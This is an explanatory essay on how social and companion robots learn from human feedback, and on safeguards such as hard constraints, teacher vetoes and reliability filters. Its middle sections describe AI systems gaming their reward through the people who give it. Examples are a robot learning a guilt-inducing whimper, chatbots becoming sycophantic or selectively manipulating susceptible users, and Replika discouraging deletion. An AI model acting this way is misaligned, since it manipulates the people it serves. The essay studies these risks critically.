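Adding reasons to choices helped a great deal, but regularisation did at least as well without asking for explanations. At the lower weight, too, regularisation alone slightly outperformed reasons alone on both measures, though combining reasons with regularisation kept the vehicle furthest from obstacles. The study therefore gives only weak support for the extra effort of collecting reasons, at least when the chosen reasons are an additional prediction target. ReCouPLe makes stronger use of reasons, but its tests did not require people to supply them.

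### Choosing which behaviours to show

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so a robot has to choose its examples well. Asking someone to rank three behaviours gives it more information than asking them to compare two. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to rankings by treating them as repeated choices of the best remaining behaviour. With predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best behaviour has a 67% chance of coming first, and the second has a 73% chance of beating the third. The expected order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%.

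A common strategy is to ask the person to rank the behaviours whose ranking would teach the robot most. These behaviours differ clearly from one another, but the robot currently expects the person to like them equally. Once the robot has nearly learned the person's preferences, the behaviours it still expects the person to like equally are often mediocre. The person therefore keeps seeing poor examples and may conclude that the robot has learned nothing.

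Another method, the evolution strategy CMA-ES, shows a person a few random samples from a cloud of possible behaviours around its current best guess. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the samples the person ranked highly and stretches the cloud in directions that have led to improvement. The samples get better over time, but they may be so similar that the person can hardly tell them apart, which makes the rankings unreliable.

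*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG (IG stands for information gain). The algorithm draws many samples from the cloud, sorts them into one group for each example to be shown, and shows the centre of each group.

For a robot learning how far away to stop, the cloud might be centred on 1 metre. Random samples could be 0.95, 1 and 1.05 metres, which feel almost the same. Grouping many samples first might produce 0.75, 1 and 1.25 metres. If the owner ranks 1.25 first, the cloud moves outwards, and the next three examples will be distinct and closer to what she wants.

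Fourteen people tried all three algorithms with physical robots. They taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger with its head movements, and taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. Each time, they watched three movements and ranked them. They could also keep one favourite for reference, because people in a pilot study had wanted to look back at earlier movements.

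| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Most informative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Rank among the three (0 to 2, higher is better) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

All the advantages of CMA-ES-IG in this table were statistically significant except its lead in ease of use over the most informative examples. But participants rated the experience of teaching, and the study did not independently measure how well each algorithm had learned their preferences. In simulations, the most informative examples led to slightly more accurate estimates when behaviour was described with four numbers, while CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. The study with people used four numbers for the handovers and six for the gestures. Participants may therefore have preferred an algorithm that learned no better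 but whose progress they could see.

That can still be useful, since an owner who sees no progress will stop teaching. However, the participants were university students, and the robots chose from 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures that the researchers had prepared. A manufacturer would need a similar collection for each kind of social behaviour.

### When people want different things

The examples so far have assumed a single preference to learn. Suppose instead that six out of ten residents of a care home prefer a lively greeting and the other four prefer a quiet one. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will give the lively greeting a lead of about 0.4 points, which correctly represents the 60/40 split. But a policy that simply maximises this reward will give everyone the lively greeting, including the four who prefer a quiet one.

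The robot could learn a separate reward model for each resident. This respects everyone's wishes, but each model has only a few judgements to learn from, so one careless answer can have a large effect. The manufacturer would also have to check a separate policy for every person, which is a serious burden for a device that needs medical approval.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called PREC, which learns a few policies for groups of people with similar preferences. First, a neural network learns to describe movements from everyone's recordings, without using any judgements. The program then repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains that person's judgements, and retrains each group's reward model mainly on its members' judgements. Other people's judgements keep a small weight so that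 small groups have enough data to learn from. Finally, the program trains one policy per group.

Suppose a resident has judged five greetings. One group's reward model gives each of her judgements a probability of 0.8, and another's gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of all five judgements is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, under the first model and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, under the second. If both groups were equally likely at the start, she has a 91% chance of belonging to the first. The robot can then use what it has learned from that group's other members without asking her about every greeting.

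PREC learns from "good" and "bad" labels instead of comparisons, though the same grouping could work with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Kim and colleagues tested it with 30 simulated users who judged the movements of four simulated walking bodies. Each user supplied 50 or 100 labels. With three or five groups, PREC achieved higher average satisfaction than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, and it also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. These advantages largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

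The simulated users had stable preferences built from three features, including posture and energy use. Real people may change their minds or fit none of the groups. The designer also chooses the number of groups. If there are too few, an unusual preference will be merged into a larger group and lost, just as it would be in an average. Kim and colleagues plan to test PREC with real people and robots.

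Grouping also cannot settle a conflict between people in the same room. If one resident wants a song and her neighbour wants silence, the robot needs a rule for whose preference counts, because more comparisons will only measure their disagreement more precisely.

### General reward models and manners

A robot that came with a good general reward model would need less feedback from its owner. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built such a model for handling objects. Robometer takes a video and an instruction, such as putting a marker in a holder, and estimates how far the robot has progressed and whether it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

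Liang and colleagues trained their model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. For successful attempts, they labelled progress as rising from 0 to 1 over the video. They had no such labels for many of the failed attempts, so they used comparisons. A program paired successful attempts with failures, paired videos of the right task with videos of a different one, and ran parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. It could label these pairs without asking people which video they preferred.

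Training on comparisons made the model much better at ranking attempts. Liang and colleagues measured how well it ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new recordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

The rewards also worked on a physical robot arm. In one task, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards. With another reward model, the success rate reached 55%, partly because that model often gave full reward for picking up the wrong object.

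For a social robot, such a model could already judge whether a practical request was carried out, such as whether the cup reached the table. It could also be a starting point for learning manners. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on a new collection of robot failures, its score for ranking attempts rose from 0.44 to 0.80. Training it on comparisons between polite and impolite behaviour might help similarly, but they did not try this. Their main tests all involved handling objects, and none measured whether people felt comfortable with the robot.

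Progress is also a poor measure of social behaviour. A robot that moves steadily towards a visitor makes constant progress on the instruction "greet the guest", even if the guest is backing away. A good listener may do almost nothing for several minutes, and so show little progress. Robometer uses no more than eight frames from each video, so it could miss a brief flinch, and it has no data on the force of a handshake. Its automatic comparisons teach it that finishing a task is better than failing, but a robot can learn only from people's own choices whether an owner would rather have her cup handed over slowly or put down beside her without a word.

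## Robots that learn to influence the people who reward them

A robot that learns from its owner's reactions usually treats her preferences as fixed. But a companion robot may live with her for years, and its behaviour can affect her mood, habits and eventually her preferences. Because its reward comes from her reactions, the robot can increase that reward by changing her as well as by serving the preferences she already has.

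### How a sad goodbye can pay

Suppose a companion robot records a reward of 1 each time its owner strokes it. How often she does so depends partly on her state, such as whether she is in a hurry, feels guilty, or has got into the habit of stopping at the door, and the robot's behaviour affects that state. The robot can therefore get more strokes by doing something she already enjoys, or by changing her so that she strokes it more. The learning rule receives only the number of strokes, so it treats both alike.

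Some of these changes are good for her. If the robot coaxes her into an evening walk that improves her mood, she may stroke it more and be healthier. But the same rule also rewards changes that don't benefit her.

For example, when she leaves for work each morning, the robot can wave, or it can lower its head and whimper. Waving earns one stroke. The first time the robot whimpers, she is puzzled and leaves without touching it. She feels bad about this all day, and from then on she comforts the robot with two strokes whenever it whimpers. If γ is the discount factor from one morning to the next, the two habits are worth

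waving: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

whimpering: 0 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ / (1 − γ)

Whimpering is worth more whenever γ is above 0.5. At 0.9, whimpering is worth 18 and waving 10.

She is giving the extra strokes to console the robot, and they don't show that she likes the new goodbye. She may well think that mornings have become harder. The reward signal has increased without any improvement in her judgement of the robot. If she starts missing her bus or turning down invitations so that the robot won't be alone, its behaviour also conflicts with her interests.

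### Learners that look ahead and learners that do not

A robot that values future reward has a reason to give up a stroke today if this will lead its owner to stroke it more tomorrow. How far ahead it looks depends partly on the length of its time steps. With the hand-shaking Pepper's discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every five seconds, a reward 38 minutes away keeps about 1% of its value. Such a robot could learn to influence a visitor during a conversation, but tomorrow's strokes would have almost no effect on its choices. If each morning's goodbye were one time step instead, tomorrow's strokes would keep 99% of their value.

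With a discount factor of 0, the robot has no reason to give up reward now for more later, but it can still end up whimpering. Suppose waving has a value of 1 and whimpering 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the robot occasionally tries whimpering at random. The first whimper earns nothing, so whimpering's value stays at 0. The second earns two strokes, which raises the value to 1, and the third raises it to 1.5, above the value of waving. The robot now whimpers every morning. Its random exploration accidentally changed how its owner responds to whimpering, and it then learned from her new responses.

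TAMER's discount factor is also 0, so it relies on its trainer to judge long-term effects. That is reasonable when she is judging whether a robot should turn left. But she is less likely to notice a gradual effect on herself, and her feedback will not reflect an effect she has missed.

The manufacturer can also introduce the long-term comparison that the learning rule lacks. Suppose it tests two versions of the robot for 30 mornings each and keeps the one that gets more strokes. The waving version gets 30 and the whimpering version gets 58, so the manufacturer keeps the whimpering one. Neither version has to take later mornings into account, because the manufacturer compares their totals over the whole month.

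### Social reward hacking

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour *social reward hacking*. It defines the term as an AI system using social and relational cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in a way that puts the system's short-term rewards ahead of the person's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, more personal information or a better rating.

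Social reward hacking combines reward hacking with social engineering. In reward hacking, a robot might break vases to earn praise for clearing up the pieces. In social engineering, a fraudster gains someone's trust to get access to their money or secrets. A social reward hacker might make a person feel guilty and then earn reward when she acts on the guilt.

Unlike a fraudster, a learning system can deceive people without intending to. Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can guard against an outside attacker more easily than against a side effect of a relationship they value.

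They also argue that a relationship shapes both the person's goals, which a learning system is supposed to serve, and her perception of the system, which determines her feedback. An owner who has grown fond of her robot may want different things from it than she did at first, and may also judge the same behaviour more kindly. Either change would raise her ratings, so the robot could not tell from them whether it had improved.

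The whimpering robot uses a social cue and changes how its owner feels about leaving. Whether this counts as social reward hacking depends on how it affects her life. It is hard to say that her well-being has suffered if she enjoys a short cuddle and still catches her bus, but the same whimper fits the definition if she gives up seeing her friends. This makes the definition hard to apply, because the robot cannot measure her long-term well-being and she may later disagree with what she wants now.

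Kirk and colleagues discuss emotional tactics that stop people from ending a relationship with an AI system. They report that Replika, a companion chatbot, has directly discouraged users from deleting the app. Strong attachment can have a similar effect without such appeals, since users of AI companions have described distress during routine maintenance and grief when a service closed. The whimper at the door is a milder version of Replika's tactic, as it only discourages the owner from leaving for the day.

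### What chatbots learned from approval

The best evidence that training on human approval can lead a system to please or manipulate people comes from chatbots. They receive far more feedback than household robots, and researchers can test many versions cheaply. The results therefore show that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would do so in a robot.

The simplest result is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a person when this is not warranted. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed people's comparisons between chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A reward model trained on these choices can therefore learn to favour agreement. Sycophancy does not require planning ahead, because flattery can earn a good rating straight away.

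OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The case also shows how a developer can miss the problem in testing. A trial with a small number of users had looked favourable, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

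In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while mostly behaving appropriately with the others. Flattery aimed at everybody is fairly easy to notice, but a small trial could easily miss this selective manipulation. If 2% of customers are susceptible and a company tests its robot with 30 people, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 30 will be susceptible.

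These users were programs, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from exploitable feedback but doesn't measure how many real people would give such feedback. A companion robot's opportunity would also be different, because it might meet only one owner but would have months to find out what she responds to.

### What constant agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants in total, on how sycophantic chatbots affect their users. The sycophantic chatbot actively supported whatever the user thought, while a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. The researchers produced these styles with written instructions, not by training the chatbots on ratings.

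In the first two studies, people said they valued emotional support and affirmation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. After discussing a personal problem with one of the chatbots, however, they rated the sycophantic one higher than the neutral one for both support and affirmation. They did not find its practical advice significantly better.

In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined talking about it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough. Both differences were small, at about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

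The fourth study lasted three weeks, so it is the most relevant to a companion robot. Its 1,364 participants either had a conversation with an assigned chatbot every other day or, in a control group, used no chatbot. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with other people.

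Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. Both groups felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. They also considered whether the chatbot had turned people against those they were in conflict with, but in a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

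A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and it might shrink or grow after three weeks. The study compared two styles of chatbot, so it doesn't show that talking to a chatbot is worse than not talking to one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, yet users still felt more understood by the sycophantic one as the weeks went on. A companion that remembers its owner's life might have a stronger effect, but the study did not test this.

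In the last study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

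Training a robot on such choices would make it more sycophantic. The feedback would not reflect any harm to the owner's friendships, because that harm appears weeks later and in conversations the robot has no part in.

### What a body adds

People can become attached to a machine that has no body. Kirk and colleagues recall ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor's secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. People also bond with physical machines, and some owners have mourned their robot dogs.

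A robot can influence its owner in some ways that an app can't. It can wait in the hallway when she puts her coat on, and she can't just close it. It can press against her leg, which she may find comforting, and the stroke she gives it in return becomes its reward. It can also detect whether she hesitates at the door, which gives it more feedback on each attempt to keep her from leaving.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) reviews three experiments on robot persuasion. In one, people estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar while NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to change their answers. NAO either gave the number its computer vision system had counted or said it would be happy if they used its guess. The emotional appeal influenced people significantly more, although it gave them no reason to think the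 guess was accurate.

In another experiment, cleaning robots asked people to get out of the way. One appeal presented the robot as a poor cleaner that was just doing its job, and another joked about partying together afterwards. In a third experiment, a Pepper robot acted as the experimenter and guided participants through a study. A hidden person operated the robot, but it spoke of "my study" and of the rewards it would give participants.

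Babel and colleagues use these examples to distinguish degrees of humanity that a robot can claim. It can look human while reminding people that it is a machine, imply that it has goals of its own, or claim to have feelings. They consider claims to have feelings permissible only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide. They also count wordless expressions of emotion as claims, including the robot's whimpering at the door.

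The experiments suggest that a robot's emotional appeals can work, but the researchers had prepared the robots' approaches in advance, so the experiments do not show a robot learning to make such appeals from human reward. Williams and colleagues did show learned manipulation, but in language models. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to give a physical robot several possible appeals, reward it according to people's reactions, and see which ones it came to use most.

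A single household robot might learn slowly, because an owner who leaves once a day provides only 365 goodbyes a year. A manufacturer that pooled data from 10,000 robots would collect as many goodbyes in a day as one owner provides in 27 years. It could then send the most successful goodbye to every robot in a software update.

### Companions with moods, memories and settings

A robot may whimper when its owner leaves because its designer programmed it to, not because it learned to. The designer could have given it a loneliness value that rises when nobody touches it and falls when somebody does, and a rule that makes it whimper when the value is high. An owner can test whether the whimpering is learned by consistently stroking the robot when it whimpers. The robot should whimper less if stroking only lowers its loneliness value, and more if it learns from stroking as a reward.

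A preset mood can still influence the owner. If stroking the robot stops an unpleasant whimper, the owner becomes more likely to stroke it next time. This is negative reinforcement in the psychologist's sense, but here the robot's behaviour reinforces the owner's. The robot doesn't need to learn anything, because the designer has decided in advance what the owner will learn.

Casio's Moflin, a furry robot small enough to hold in one hand, seems closer to the preset kind. According to BGR's *4 Robot Companions That High-Tech Pet Lovers Need To See*, it may express loneliness or sadness if its owner neglects it, and joy if she hugs it. Casio says its full range of emotions takes about 50 days to develop. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) reports that Moflin apparently becomes more expressive the more people pet or hug it. Fixed rules for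 changing its moods and personality could produce all of this, and neither article describes a program that tries different behaviours and repeats those that earn the most hugs.

The makers of Familiar, a furry robot, claim that it can learn much more. Banino (2026) interviewed one of the company's founders in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*. The company showed a prototype in May 2026 and expects to start selling the robot in 2027. Familiar is supposed to learn its owners' routines, feelings and moods, and how to respond to each. If someone has been staring at a phone for too long, it might come over and invite them to get up, go outside or play with it.

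This description doesn't specify how the robot learns that a response was appropriate. If the reward is that its owner goes outside, the robot will learn to get her to put down her phone and leave the house. If the reward is that she strokes it, it may learn to interrupt her so that she will put down her phone and play with it.

The company's co-founder, Ira Renfrew, told Banino that the company does not profit from the time people spend with the robot, and that it measures success by whether they end up more connected to their lives. This would remove a commercial motive for making the robot hard to leave. But a program that learns from strokes is rewarded for getting them whether or not anybody makes money from them, so the choice of reward also matters.

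### Why Sharp made a ruder robot

Poketomo, a pocket-sized robot meerkat from the Japanese company Sharp, talks to its owner using a language model. Sharp (2025) announced that the robot would remember conversations, places it had visited and things it had seen, and become a more understanding partner over time. Sharp does not mention learning from human reward, and stored notes, like the one about jokes during phone calls, would be enough to produce these changes.

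The first Poketomo had an innocent, encouraging character. In August 2026, Sharp (2026) announced a second one, due for release that December, whose character is self-assured and a little gruff but caring towards its owner. If someone calls the first robot cute, it thanks them happily, while the second protests that it is not a cute character at all.

Sharp's Miho Kagei explained the decision in 大河原's (2026) article, *生意気で口が悪い新型「ポケとも」、シャープのAI対話ロボが目指す世界観*. Users had asked for a robot that would sometimes tease them or get angry, unlike a character that only affirms. Tokyo Weekender (2026) makes the stronger claim that people quickly grew tired of a robot that validated everything they said. Sharp also had commercial reasons. The gruff meerkat was already popular in the company's online manga, and the first robot had sold over 10,000 units, slightly below plan. Kagei expected the new character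 to help sell the old one too.

The requests suggest that owners can correct an overly agreeable robot, at least when they can tell its maker what is wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding that most people chose the sycophantic chatbot. The difference may be that those people chose after short conversations, whereas Poketomo's owners had lived with its character for months. However, participants in the three-week study did not tire of the sycophantic chatbot, and Sharp has not said how many customers made the request. Even a small minority of owners would justify a second model, and the rest could keep the first.

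The gruff Poketomo also changes with its owner's behaviour. It may not call her by name at first, but it becomes closer to her as they spend time together. Sharp's product planner described this to 大河原 as part of how the character is set up, so it sounds like a designed progression rather than a policy the robot learns from approval. Some of the first model's agreeableness may have come from its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the second model also uses. GPT-4o mini is smaller than the language model in the withdrawn update.

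A robot that is rude at first may be just as manipulative as one that is friendly from the start. An owner may value its affection more if she has had to earn it, and Tokyo Weekender describes the gradual softening as creating an illusion of earned affection. Sharp also charges by the amount of conversation, at 495 yen a month for up to 400 conversations, 990 yen for 800, 1,980 yen for 1,600 and 3,300 yen for an unlimited number. The higher prices may partly cover the cost of running the language model, but Sharp still takes in more money from owners who talk more. If it ever trained Poketomo to maximise conversation, the training could produce a character that slowly warms up and is very effective at keeping owners talking.

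### The case for letting robots influence people

People buy a companion robot because it responds to them. A robot that behaved the same way however its owner treated it would be little better than a soft toy, and one that never affected her mood could not comfort her. So it makes no sense to object to every change a robot causes in the person who rewards it.

People also shape one another. If a friend laughs at someone's stories, that person will tell more of them and may even develop a different sense of humour. Like the imaginary robot, a dog can learn to whine at the door because its owner comes back to stroke it, and few people would call that manipulation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preferences are hard to separate from undue influence. Someone who starts to enjoy walking because a robot encouraged her has not lost her freedom for that reason alone.

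Some people seem to benefit from artificial companions. Users have said that a companion chatbot eased their loneliness, and the support some of them felt may have helped prevent suicide. Others have described dependence, anxiety and depression. Since February 2026, Casio has supplied its Moflin robot to a Tokyo hospital to keep children company. The Straits Times does not report whether it has helped them. A child who cannot see her family or pets may still have good reason to want a robot that responds to a hug.

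The comparison with a dog is only partly convincing. A dog that whines may be lonely, so an owner who comforts it may be meeting a real need. The robot's whimper can earn strokes even when the robot has no such need. A robot could also learn from many more people than a dog does, and its most effective whimper could be copied to 10,000 other robots.

These differences give a robot's maker more responsibility for the effects of the robot's influence, though they do not make that influence harmful. To find out whether a sad goodbye is harmless, the maker would have to ask owners whether they still go out as often as they would like, because the number of strokes at the door does not measure this.

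## Limits on what feedback may teach

The maker of a companion robot could prevent it from learning to whimper at goodbyes by removing whimpering from the list of actions it can choose. Stroking the robot could still change how it says goodbye in other ways. Designers can also let a person veto each action before the robot carries it out, or limit whose feedback the robot learns from.

### Rules that praise cannot change

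A robot can safely learn from feedback how close to stand, how fast to talk and whether to joke, because a poor choice is annoying but easy to reverse. Grip force and arm speed need fixed limits, because a mistake can injure someone, who may not be the person giving the praise. Privacy and honesty need fixed rules for similar reasons. An owner might reward the robot for repeating what her guests said in the next room, or for telling her that she has taken her tablets when she hasn't.

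A designer can discourage speeding by subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward, or prevent it with a hard constraint that removes movements above the speed limit from the robot's choices. Suppose a robot hands out toys at a party. Each child gives it 1 point of praise for a slow handover and 3 points for a fast one, because it looks funnier. The program subtracts 5 points whenever the arm exceeds the speed limit.

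| Children watching | Slow handover | Fast handover, after the penalty | Choice with a penalty | Choice with a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | Slow | Slow |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Slow | Slow |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Fast | Slow |

An engineer who tested the penalty with one or two children would think it worked. A larger penalty would help, but enough praise could still outweigh it. With the hard constraint, the robot picks the permitted action with the highest value, so the value of a fast handover doesn't matter.

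The constraint must be outside the part of the program that learns, for example in the motor controller, or training could change it. The program must also credit praise to the movement the robot made. If the policy selects a fast handover and the controller slows it down, the program should record the children's praise as praise for a slow handover.

Hard constraints prevent the robot from making sensible exceptions, such as moving quickly to catch a falling glass. The robot also needs a safe default for situations in which every action breaks a rule, and stopping may be unsafe if someone is leaning on its arm. A constraint is also only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. Joint sensors measure speed directly, but checking whether a sentence is honest requires another program, which can be wrong.

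Households will add their own rules. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social robots, includes rules about where a robot may go, what it may do at certain times, how it may use objects and how it should treat particular people. The robot must still carry out requests, so it cannot keep the rules by refusing every one. An owner should be able to change a household rule by saying so, but not by accident. If she laughs when the robot enters a bedroom that is off limits, the rule should stay in force.

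### A teacher with a veto

Fixed rules prevent only the harms somebody foresaw, and nobody can list every tactless thing a robot might do. SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) lets a human teacher check each action before the robot carries it out. *SPARC* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method for therapy with autistic children, to reduce the effort of controlling a robot by hand. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of it in two English primary schools.

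The robot starts without a policy, so the teacher selects its first actions on a tablet. She also marks which features of the situation were relevant, and the program stores these with the action. It soon starts proposing actions itself, and the teacher can respond in three ways:

- If she confirms the proposal, or does nothing for a short time, the robot carries it out. Acceptance counts as a reward of 1.
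- If she cancels it, the robot does nothing and the program stores a reward of −1.
- If she chooses another action, the robot carries that out and learns from her choice, ignoring its own proposal.

To make its next proposal, the program compares the current situation with the stored examples. For each action, it finds the most similar example and uses that example's reward to predict whether the teacher would approve.

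The children played a game in which they had to keep animals alive by feeding them the right food. The robot, a NAO, could choose among 655 actions, such as moving an animal towards its food, encouraging the child or repeating a rule. In one session, the robot proposed congratulating a child who had just tried to feed wheat to a snake. The teacher instead had the robot move a dragonfly close to a fly, as a hint.

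Senft and colleagues divided 75 children aged eight to ten into three groups of 25. One group had a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions, another had a robot that was learning under supervision, and the third had a robot that used the resulting policy without supervision. One teacher, a psychology PhD student who did not know how the algorithm worked, supervised all 25 learning sessions, which took a little over three hours in total.

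For each of the five main types of action, the unsupervised robot's delay after a child fed an animal was similar to the teacher's, but the robot used four of the five types significantly more or less often than she had. Children in both groups with an active robot discovered more correct pairs of animals and food during the game than children with the passive robot.

However, the children did not learn more. Between the first and last tests, they gained on average 12% of the knowledge they had been missing with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the unsupervised one. These differences were too small to show any effect. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well as the learned one, since they compared it only with the teacher's control and with a robot that gave no help.

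SPARC was supposed to reduce the teacher's workload over time, but the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she chose herself stayed roughly constant across the 25 sessions. She wrote in her diary, however, that she found the robot overwhelming at first, trusted it more from about the twelfth session, and eventually found it easy to control. Even then, she tended to stop it from carrying out valid suggestions. The robot made proposals too often for her to judge each one properly.

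This affects what the robot learns as well as the teacher's workload. In the third session, the teacher wrote that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. The program would have recorded each cancellation as disapproval, even when the proposal was good. A teacher can also approve bad proposals by looking away from the tablet, because the program treats whatever she doesn't cancel as approved.

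SPARC's main advantage is that the robot can learn from real children without trying random actions on them. In a 2017 comparison on a robot-teaching task, Senft and others also found that it made learning safer and faster than teaching by reward alone. However, it requires a competent adult at a tablet throughout the training. A school or clinic might provide one, but few families could, and how well the veto protects a child depends on the adult's judgement.

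### Mistaken, joking and hostile teachers

People at home will sometimes give bad feedback. An owner may misunderstand what the robot perceived, a problem that the tracking alarm on the robot Nexi was meant to reduce. A teenager may praise the robot for insulting his sister, or someone may train it to frighten or control another member of the household.

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found in simulations that even a small proportion of bad advice considerably impaired learning. Lowering the learner's "obedience", so that it disregarded some of the advice, helped when advice was inconsistent. However, a robot that ignores advice at random also ignores some of the good advice.

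A more selective defence is to estimate how reliable each person is. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) does this by estimating C, the reliability in the policy shaping formula. Suppose the teenager is right only 20% of the time. If the robot assumes he is right 80% of the time, two approvals from him raise its estimate of the probability that an insult is appropriate to 94%. If it has correctly estimated C as 0.2, the same two approvals lower that probability to 6%.

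A teacher who is usually wrong can be useful. Suppose the owner, who is right 90% of the time, approves of a greeting, and the teenager, who is usually wrong, disapproves of it. Together, their feedback makes it 97% likely that the greeting is right. Only a teacher who is right half the time contributes nothing.

Yamagata and colleagues tested their method in a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer commented on about a fifth of the moves. The method's estimates of the trainers' reliability converged on the true values, and the program learned better than one that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for every trainer. With a single trainer, assuming the wrong reliability severely harmed performance.

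The same person may also give reliable feedback in some situations and not in others. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) presents a filter called REPaIR that checks feedback separately for each action in each situation by comparing it with the total reward the robot earned by the end of the attempt.

For example, suppose that the totals so far range from −10 to 90, and the best attempt that included a certain move scored 80. The filter's trust in praise for that move is

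(80 − (−10)) / (90 − (−10)) = 0.9

and its trust in criticism of the move is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The program keeps feedback above an upper threshold, reverses it below a lower one and discards anything in between. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.05, it would keep the praise and discard the criticism.

In simulation, REPaIR helped most when feedback was often wrong. When feedback was perfect, TAMER usually learned worse with REPaIR than it did by trusting the teacher. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tried REPaIR on a physical robot arm that was learning to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system that lost sight of the cup when the arm blocked its view. The arm averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680 and 1,027 for two fixed levels of trust, but each version had only five runs and the difference was not statistically significant.

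Scherf (2022) extended the idea from evaluations to advice about what to do next, and proposed using models of people's behaviour as another way to detect when their advice might be inaccurate.

Yamagata's method and REPaIR both need a trustworthy reward to check people's feedback against, such as points in a game or a gripper that has closed around a cup. That makes them hard to use for teaching manners, because no sensor can detect whether the teenager or his sister is right about the insult.

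### When teachers can be checked only against each other

Without a trustworthy reward, a program can still compare teachers with one another. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, combined "good" and "bad" labels from several imperfect trainers and got more accurate results than with majority or weighted voting. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, did something similar for preference comparisons. They gave each person k a trust value α, which the program learns together with the reward model r:

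P(person k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ converts a lead in points into a probability, so a lead of one point becomes 73%. If α is positive, the program relies on the person's choices. If α is near zero, it ignores them, and if α is negative, it reverses them.

Two opposite explanations fit the same choices equally well. Suppose two parents prefer polite greetings and three teenagers choose rude ones as a joke. The program could conclude that politeness is worth one point more and the teenagers are hostile, or that rudeness is worth one point more and the parents are hostile. Under either explanation, each parent has a 73% chance of choosing the polite greeting and each teenager has a 27% chance.

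Hosseini and colleagues give every teacher equal trust at the start, so the larger group determines which explanation the program chooses. In synthetic tests where most teachers were reliable, it chose correctly about 99% of the time. It also outperformed other methods in four simulated control tasks with unreliable teachers. In the family of five, the same procedure would probably favour the teenagers' feedback.

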